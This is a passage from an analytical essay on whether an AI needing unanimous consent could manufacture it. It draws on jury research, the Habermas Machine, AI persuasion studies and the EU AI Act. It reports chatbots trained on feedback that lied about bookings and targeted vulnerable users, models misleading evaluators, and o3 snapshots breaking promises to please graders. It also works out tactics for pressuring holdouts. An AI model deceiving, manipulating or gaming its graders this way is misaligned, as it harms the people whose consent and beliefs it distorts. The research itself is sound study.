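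Some philosophers doubt that any list of conditions will work. Shlomo Cohen argues that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has, such as secrecy or playing on a psychological weakness, and that no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. A unanimity rule needs a line because it must either allow the AI to build the reservoir or forbid it. Wherever people draw that line, an AI that wants to build has reason to choose the most effective method that is only just permitted, as the sender in the persuasion models left the voter only just willing to approve. People could allow for this by treating every doubtful case as a refusal. Carl's objection would then still count after a year of friendship, but so would many objections that people had honestly given up.

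## Experiments on people under pressure to agree

Tests of consent matter most if people tend to give in when a group needs their agreement. Juries provide some of the best evidence on this, because many courts require unanimous verdicts and researchers can vary the requirement in mock trials. Experiments with AI are newer. Most measure how much opinions change, and none lets participants veto something that will happen to them.

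### Unanimous and majority juries

For their book *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington recruited volunteers from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties and formed 69 juries of twelve. Every jury watched the same filmed re-enactment of a murder trial. A third needed all twelve votes for a verdict, a third needed ten, and a third needed eight. Jurors wrote down their preferred verdict before deliberating, and the researchers filmed the discussions to record who spoke and what they talked about. Saltzburg reviews the book and reports its main results in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (1985).

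| | 12 of 12 votes | 10 of 12 votes | 8 of 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 0 juries | 5 juries | 1 jury |
| Second-degree murder | 13 juries | 13 juries | 13 juries |
| Manslaughter | 7 juries | 5 juries | 8 juries |
| No verdict | 3 juries | 0 juries | 1 jury |
| Average deliberation | 138 minutes | 103 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Average holdouts when a jury reached a verdict | 0 | 1.61 | 2.89 |

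Second-degree murder was the most common verdict under every rule, although only about a quarter of jurors had preferred it at the start. The rule affected the discussion more than the verdict. Requiring unanimity gave minorities more of a hearing. Members of small factions were more likely to speak, large factions gained members more slowly, and juries voted later. Jurors under the majority rules thought their deliberations were less careful and less serious, yet jurors on the juries that needed ten votes were the most confident in their verdicts, and this was true even of dissenters.

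Saltzburg admires the study but doubts that it proves unanimity superior. Most of the jurors had served before and knew that unanimity was the norm, so they may have taken the unusual instruction as a hint to stop once they had enough votes. Nobody had told them to consider the minority's views first. Hastie and his co-authors regarded first-degree murder as too harsh a verdict, and only majority juries returned it. But the ten-vote juries happened to start with more supporters of that verdict (28 per cent of jurors, against 21 per cent in the unanimous juries).

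Saltzburg also suspects that second-degree murder looked correct partly because unanimous juries tend to settle on it as a compromise. A murder verdict is supposed to state what happened, but twelve jurors can agree on a middle option that few of them believe. Compromise is more appropriate in a negotiation over a reservoir, where each side can give something up.

### Changed votes and changed minds

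A holdout who votes with the majority may have been convinced or may have given up. To tell the difference, researchers have to ask jurors privately what they think. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, 863 people in 64 mock juries filled in a questionnaire before and after deliberating. Each jury watched a roughly hour-long film of a rape or assault trial, then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half the juries had to try for unanimity, and the other half needed only a simple majority.

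Among jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict, the share who thought the verdict should be guilty fell from 33 per cent before deliberation to 20 per cent afterwards. Among jurors deciding by majority rule, it was 32 per cent both times. Most juries had started with a majority for acquittal, so those who favoured conviction were usually the ones under pressure. Jurors reported their new opinions in a private questionnaire, which suggests that the unanimity rule changed their opinions as well as their votes.

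Even so, the Scottish Government report asks whether these jurors changed their positions because they were convinced or so that the jury could finish. A juror who has just voted to acquit may want her questionnaire to match her vote. The jurors also filled in the questionnaire soon after the verdict, so the figures can't show whether their new opinions lasted.

The pressure to agree produced acquittals much more reliably than convictions. Of the 25 unanimity juries that started with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted and one failed to reach a verdict. Of the six that started with a majority for conviction, one convicted and five failed to reach a verdict. These numbers are small, and the researchers had written the trials to be finely balanced. But jurors may have been more willing to let a guilty person go than to convict someone who might be innocent. An objector who thinks a plan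 will do serious and irreversible harm might resist the pressure just as strongly.

In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analysed a survey of about 3,500 jurors from real felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Each juror was asked what the verdict would have been "if it were entirely up to you as a one-person jury". Depending on how Waters and Hans measured the jury's verdict, between 38 and 54 per cent of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently.

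By the strictest of these measures, 351 jurors disagreed with the majority of their jury. Only 82 of them held out until the jury failed to reach a verdict, and the other 269 (77 per cent) went along with the majority. As in Scotland, jurors who wanted to acquit held out more often (35 per cent) than those who wanted to convict (12.5 per cent). Waters and Hans warn that some jurors may have answered with the opinion they held before deliberating. Some of the 269 may therefore have been persuaded.

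Dissenters who went along with the verdict were more likely than other jurors to report having too little time to express their views. Dissenters also seem to have been more likely to hold out when there were others on the jury. Juries that reached a verdict despite private disagreement usually had just one dissenter, while half of the hung juries had three or more.

Together, the studies suggest that a unanimity rule changes some people's minds and silences others who still disagree. A vote count can't distinguish between the two groups. Minorities do get a better hearing under the rule, and *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, by Diamond, Rose and Murphy, uses recordings of real civil juries to question the trend towards dropping it. But although longer discussion gives a minority time to argue, the majority can also use that time to wear it down.

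### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI mediator can look for wording that everyone will accept, whereas jurors have to persuade one another. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

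A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write a short opinion in private. A language model then drafts 16 candidate group statements. The team trained the model on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.

A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, based on what that member wrote. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting method in which near-identical drafts do not split the vote. It repeats this procedure to produce several winning statements, which the members rank themselves. Each member then writes a private critique of the group's favourite. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier favourite, and the members rank these too.

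This procedure doesn't require unanimity, because the simulated election can choose a statement that one member dislikes. An earlier version, from 2022, came closer to requiring it. Its developers tried several ways of combining members' predicted approval, including one that counted only the approval of the member predicted to like a statement least.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and made one randomly chosen member of each the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

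After the machine revised a statement using participants' critiques, they preferred the new version to the original in roughly two thirds of cases. This might have been only because they had put more work into it, so the team ran another experiment in which some revisions came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. Participants preferred the revisions that used the critiques.

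Participants' opinions also changed. They rated their agreement with a position on each question before and after the discussions. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, and the other sets showed similar shifts. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not become more united.

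Participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds and a move towards the group in 30 per cent. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of rounds, participants reported no change but still preferred the group statement. Perhaps the machine's wording expressed their opinion better than their own, or perhaps they had shifted without noticing. We can't tell which from the survey.

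The findings on minorities resemble those on juries. In groups that disagreed, people on the minority side made up 29 per cent of members on average. The team measured the weight given to their opinions by placing each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". That weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave dissenters more than their proportional share of the text. But the participants moved, on average, towards the majority. The majority side grew in about 30 per cent of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent.

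The team then recruited 200 people representative of the British population for a virtual citizens' assembly, in which all groups discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

### What the design can show about manipulation

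When many separate groups move in the same direction, they may have found the better arguments, or the AI mediator may have pushed them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved towards "agree" more often when more of the mediator's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. That conclusion seems too strong, because their estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with no effect and also with an effect about twice that size. The measure would also miss subtler influence, such as leaving out the best argument on one side.

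The comparison with unmediated groups shows that reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce convergence. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The cause may therefore be the procedure, in which a mediator deals with each person privately and then proposes common wording, rather than anything specific to the AI.

The Habermas Machine experiments could hardly have detected manufactured consent, because nobody involved had a reason to manufacture it. Unlike the sender in economists' persuasion models, who wants a particular result, the machine had no stake in whether Britain lowers its voting age. Agreeing had no consequences for participants, who also knew that an algorithm had written the statements. A test of manipulation would need a mediator that secretly favoured one side, a check on whether participants noticed,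 and a second survey some months later.

Tessler said the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator" (quoted in Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"*, 2024). This describes the training fairly, but the model was trained for endorsement, and opinions moved anyway. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) also interprets the reduced division as a sign that some beliefs changed. A developer who wanted larger shifts could reward the system for them directly, and approval is already a common training signal for AI systems.

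The machine can't check facts either. If all five members share a mistaken belief, it can write a statement that repeats the mistake, and all five may endorse it.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some political theorists object more to the system's aim than to its results. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system puts too much value on agreement and leaves people too little to do. Participants write opinions and rate statements alone, while the machine relates their views to one another. They didn't set the agenda, because a language model proposed the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offence. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

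Another critic, Volpe, thinks the name misreads Habermas. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports his argument that Habermas did not hold that people should organise deliberation to reach consensus. Such critics tend to conclude that endorsement is a poor measure of how well people deliberated, and that participants should be able to trace and contest how the system used their words.

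Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, anticipated some of this. They accept that people may miss the personal contact of a meeting, and they recommend using the machine only within a larger process that includes a balanced choice of participants. They also say that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and need not express a single view, so people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains.

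This is a good answer to the charge that the machine suppresses disagreement, but it makes endorsement weaker evidence of consent. Carl could endorse a statement that most residents want the reservoir and that he refuses because it would cover his parents' graves. An AI that counted his endorsement as permission to build would be mistaking agreement with a description for agreement to a plan. Being able to trace and contest the wording, as the critics demand, would help Carl because he could see whether the final statement still included his refusal.

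### Newer studies of AI in groups

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes two live experiments with 894 people, who knew that an AI facilitator would join their text discussions. The researchers told the facilitator to stay neutral on contested political motions. Participants still moved towards the motions by 0.15 on a five-point scale in both experiments, though discussion alone could account for a shift this small. The researchers warn that others could use such facilitators to steer groups, and they made theirs cite a readable rule for each decision so that people could audit it.

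An AI can also influence a group by joining it as a member. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents played a game in which they wrote descriptions, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions had become by the last round. With one agent for every seven people, the descriptions became 8 per cent more similar than in all-human groups, and the agents adapted to the people's way of describing things. When agents made up most of the group, the people adapted to the agents. The final level of agreement was about the same in both cases, so someone who saw only that figure could not tell which side had adapted. But the players were choosing words for a description, and people may defend their political views or their land much harder.

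A system that predicts agreement may also overestimate it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares human groups with AI agents that replayed their discussions. Among the 45 groups in which everyone spoke, 51 per cent of the human groups reached full consensus, compared with 85 per cent of the groups of ordinary chat models and 96 per cent of the groups of reasoning models. The Habermas Machine predicts rankings differently and lets people vote on the result. But an AI that simulated people's discussion to decide whether they would all consent to a plan might find unanimity where the real people would have stayed divided.

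### How far AI persuasion moves people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion involve one person and one chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The average experimental condition raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among participants who started out opposed. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement among opponents by 26.5 points. A month after talking to one of the models, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect.

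A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human experts, including champion debaters. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Some of these people might have changed their answers after any conversation. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

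In both projects, AI systems seem to have persuaded people mainly by making a large number of factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate, with 30 per cent of claims inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded.

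The 2026 experiments found no such simple trade-off. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of false claims an AI or person made had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. So people with a veto could not be relied on to reject a plan when the case for it was inaccurate.

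*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which one open conversation with an AI had ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert campaign would have changed the vote by an estimated one percentage point, which could not be distinguished from zero. This result should lower our estimate of what hidden messages can do by themselves, though an AI companion that someone had come to love might have more influence.

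### Winning over 1,000 objectors

An effect of 10 or 15 points could decide a close election, but a unanimity rule asks for something much harder. Suppose an AI needs the consent of 1,000 objectors, and each of them yields with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them yield is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 4 in 100,000. On average, ten people will still object. To have an even chance of winning everyone over, the AI would need each person to yield with a probability of about 0.9993. If it needed the consent of eight billion objectors, it could afford a chance of failure with each one of only about 1 in 11.5 billion.

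The experimental results fall far short of these figures, and changing a survey answer is easier than giving up a farm. If we treat the 48 per cent of opponents who changed sides as a probability of yielding, an AI would win over all of five independent opponents about 2.5 per cent of the time, and all of ten less than once in 1,000 attempts.

An AI could keep trying with anyone who still objected. If each conversation had a fresh 48 per cent chance of success, twelve rounds would win over all 1,000 people about two times in three. But the people who refuse at first are probably harder to persuade than those who give way. If each objector had a 1 per cent chance of being impossible to persuade, the chance that the group contained no such person would again be 4 in 100,000, and further rounds wouldn't improve it. Most of the effect also fades within months, so people persuaded early may change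 their minds back while the AI is working on the rest. An AI that needed everyone's consent at once would therefore have a reason to hold the vote quickly.

All of this assumes that people decide independently, but the jury studies show that they don't. Suppose the 1,000 objectors belong to 20 villages of 50 people, and everyone in a village always makes the same decision. Each person still yields with probability 0.99, but the chance of unanimity is now 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. If everyone follows a single leader, it is 99 per cent. Dependence can also work against the AI. If exactly ten people always hold out, and everyone is equally likely to be among them, each person again yields with probability 0.99, but unanimity never happens. So we can infer almost nothing about the chance of unanimity from the average probability of yielding unless we also know how people affect one another.

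Pressure on the last few objectors matters most. Suppose the AI persuades each person with probability 0.99, and then each of the roughly ten who remain gives in to the others with probability r. The chance that everyone yields becomes

[1 - 0.01(1 - r)]^1000.

With r = 0, the chance of unanimity is the original 4 in 100,000. In Waters and Hans's survey, about 77 per cent of dissenting jurors went along with their jury. With r = 0.77, the chance rises to about 10 per cent, and with r = 0.9 it is 37 per cent. The AI is equally persuasive in each case, and the increase comes from people going along with their neighbours.

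The jury figure is only a rough guide. Jurors decide a stranger's fate, while Carl would be giving up his own valley, so he would probably resist longer. Ten objectors who knew about one another might also hold out better than ten who each believed they were alone. An AI seeking unanimity would therefore gain by dealing with people separately, as the Habermas Machine does for different reasons, and by telling each holdout how few were left.

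People could reduce this pressure by letting objectors find one another and by keeping the count of refusals secret. The survey offers some support for secrecy. Among jurors who wanted to acquit against the majority, those who held out were more likely to have been on a jury that used a secret ballot. This is only a correlation, and juries that were already divided may have been more likely to choose a secret ballot.

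## Evidence from systems trained or designed to win approval

We know of no deployed AI that operates under a unanimity rule, so the evidence that one would manufacture unanimous consent is indirect. It comes from systems trained or designed to win approval, such as chatbots that learn from users' ratings and web pages that must ask before tracking visitors. In the formal models described earlier, such a system can gain by influencing the people who judge it. Experiments show that language models can learn to do this, although the best-known experiments used small models and simulated users.

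### Picking out the susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each batch of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot to produce more replies like the well-rated ones.

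In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges to steal or take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged those urges. The chatbot had behaved well before training, but began giving such replies within a few rounds.

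Because few real populations consist entirely of people who reward bad advice, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. The clues hinted that the users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the chatbot also learned to target people when the clues were of another kind.

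This result suggests that ordinary training on approval could teach an AI to find the most persuadable people among those who object. An auditor might easily miss this behaviour, because only about two conversations in a random sample of 100 would involve a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between the chatbot trained with 2 per cent susceptible users and the original.

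Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed in examples from standard safety training, which made up as much as three quarters of the data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This filter often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and relied on manipulating people into not making them, which is harder to detect.

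When the researchers let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model produced its reply. But if it does, this chatbot might not count as manipulative under Noggle's 1996 definition, in which the standard is the manipulator's own ideals.

### Lowering the standard for everyone

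A chatbot can target people only if it can tell them apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault.

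Before training, the model told about 34 per cent of the posters whom readers had blamed that they were not in the wrong, and named no fault of theirs. That share rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the proportion of training users who sought validation. It did not change when training included no such users.

The model could still distinguish the two kinds of poster, but training had in effect lowered the standard it applied to everybody. When about a quarter of the training users wanted validation, it also cleared more of the people whom readers had sided with, up from 61 per cent to between 67 and 78 per cent.

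Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The share of at-fault posters the model cleared rose by 11 points among those who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who did not ask. Under the prior-consent test, Carl might say in advance that he wanted honest evidence about the reservoir, but a model trained this way could largely ignore that request.

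When users stated their goals during training, the model targeted them much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot had. It cleared at least 96 per cent of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with blamed posters who wanted something else. An assistant that remembers its users is probably closer to this case, since it can often infer what they want to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that such history often made models more agreeable.

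Zhang and colleagues also tested chatbots that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When posters who had been blamed asked for honesty, five of the six usable chatbots cleared them more often than the models they were built from did. The chatbots differ from those models in several ways, so the comparison cannot show that validation-seeking users caused the difference.

### Approval that rises without accuracy

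Training on approval can be harmful when approval rises but the answers don't improve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to score well with a "reward model", a second system that imitates human judgements. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the model was trained, evaluators approved its output more often, but the output's correctness barely changed.

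| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and made fewer obvious mistakes. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

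These results, which many people cited as evidence about ordinary training, now look much weaker. Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri reviewed the original study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and could reward only arguments that sounded right.

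When the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The code had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but the critics did not test the effect of this. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check everything either.

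That reply doesn't restore support for the claim about standard training, but it suggests where the original result might still apply. Carl cannot check every measurement behind a flood survey. If an AI's reward depended on his signature, the AI would be in much the same position as a model whose judge never saw the story, and it could get more reward from a convincing argument than from a correct one.

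### Models that follow the grader

Developers increasingly train models with automated graders, and a capable model may learn to work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that seeks high grades behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

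Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

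These snapshots had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues cite similar signs in newer models, including early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

The graders in these experiments were not people with vetoes, but enforcing a unanimity rule also requires recording whether people consent, and for a large population this would probably be automated. If developers rewarded an AI whenever the record showed consent, a model like the late o3 snapshot might aim to produce that record, and Carl's real opinion would matter to the model only as far as it affected what was recorded.

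### The GPT-4o update

Approval training had already gone wrong in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

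OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reports that the company gave too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings. This explanation fits the experiments with simulated users, but it is the company's own, and OpenAI changed several things at once.

The first remedy in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it may not discourage influence that changes what satisfies them. In Carroll and colleagues' models, a longer horizon can increase the reward from such influence.

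People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was crude and almost everyone received it. A model that flattered only the 2 per cent who liked flattery would have drawn far fewer complaints.

### Assistants in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values.

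The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in around 8 per cent of them. Users usually invited the influence by asking whether they were right, whether a partner was manipulative or what message to send.

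These figures are for conversations in which harm could have occurred. Sharma and colleagues separately counted conversations with signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent (about 720 conversations), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018 per cent (about 270), users had typically sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

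The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted values, the change that matters most for manufactured consent. But they could confirm a case only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation. Users may come back to complain about a message they regret, but they may see nothing to complain about if their values have shifted. As with Carl's silence about the dry river, we can't tell from the absence of complaints whether anyone's values were distorted.

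User ratings showed the same weakness. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations that led to actions users regretted received a smaller share. Users seem to have marked Claude down only when they recognised the harm. But the ratings cannot show whether the same users would have liked a more careful answer just as much.

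Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. Claude was excessively agreeable in 9 per cent of them, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. After training aimed at this problem, Claude Opus 4.7 had half its predecessor's rate in relationship conversations, though other changes to the model may have contributed. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Both studies used Claude to grade Claude, and their lead researchers work for Anthropic.

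Experiments give better evidence of effects on people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to an agreeable version rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who talked to a more critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. In related experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not noticeably weaken its effect. Participants also trusted the agreeable versions more and were more willing to use them again.

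This experiment measured intentions, which may not match behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred an AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

Another reason not to treat agreeable assistants as a model of manufactured consent is that an assistant can win a good rating by agreeing with Carl, while an AI that needs his signature has to change his answer. If Ana and Carl each asked an agreeable assistant about the reservoir, both might become more certain that they were right, which would make unanimity harder to reach. Flattery would help an AI mainly with plans like Ana and Ben's lawsuit, which each person supports because they expect to win.

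### Consent banners

Websites are a closer parallel because they must ask permission for something many visitors would rather refuse. European rules require a site to get consent before it stores most tracking cookies, the small files that let companies follow people around the web. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Many sites earn money from tracking, so they have a reason to design the question to get a "yes". They can also buy ready-made banners from firms that specialise in collecting consent.

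*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading suppliers of consent banners. Only 11.8 per cent met what the researchers considered the law's minimum requirements. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the request appeared as a small banner or blocked the whole page made no difference.

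If half of a site's visitors would consent when they can accept or refuse with one click, moving the refusal button to a second page would raise the share who consent to about 72 per cent, even though the site offers them nothing extra and tells them nothing new. In the terms of the first section, the cost of influence is close to zero, so influencing visitors is almost always cheaper than improving the offer.

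Regulators and courts have gradually ruled out particular designs. In Planet49 (2019), the European Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave the companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a one-click refusal and a ban on repeating a refused request for six months. The ban would limit the kind of pestering that made Carl sign in the repetition example.

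The French rule is useful because an inspector can apply it by counting clicks, without a theory of manipulation. An AI that talks to each person differently has no single banner to inspect, but a regulator could still require that refusing take no more effort than agreeing, and that a refusal end the conversation.

A banner mostly changes choices without changing preferences. Someone who clicks "accept" to get rid of a pop-up may dislike tracking as much as before, and Elster's check would reveal this if the refusal button were restored and the question asked again. The check would work much less well on someone whose preferences had come to match the AI's goal. A visitor who refuses also withholds only his own data, so the site's owner has much less reason to try to change his mind than an AI would have with a last objector.

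### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are all met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The same article bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

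The final text is broader than the draft Franklin and colleagues criticised, which mentioned only physical and psychological harm. Losing a farm could now count as significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't avoid it just by showing that it didn't mean to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as the chatbot in the booking experiment did.

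The same guidelines, which are not binding, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Under them, persuasion is open about its aims, relies on accurate and relevant information, and leaves people free to decide, though it may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself if it complies with the law. The guidelines' distinction resembles the tests based on hidden influence and has some of the same gaps. A system could state its aim and cite only accurate facts, but still choose those facts to suit the listener. Whether that counted as persuasion would depend largely on what a court considered "relevant".

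The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly its rules for high-risk systems, but the ban remained in force in 2026.

Article 5 would give Carl only partial protection. Showing him selected measurements could well be deceptive, and if the floods ruined him, the harm would probably be significant. If he lost only a little, the AI could keep the signature without breaking Article 5, although other laws might still let him cancel it. The ban is harder to apply to drying up his river. By the time the AI asked for his consent, he would know all the facts and could weigh them as well as ever, so it would be difficult to argue that anything had impaired his ability to make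 an informed decision. The ban protects people's decisions, but the AI would have changed what he wanted before he had a decision to make.
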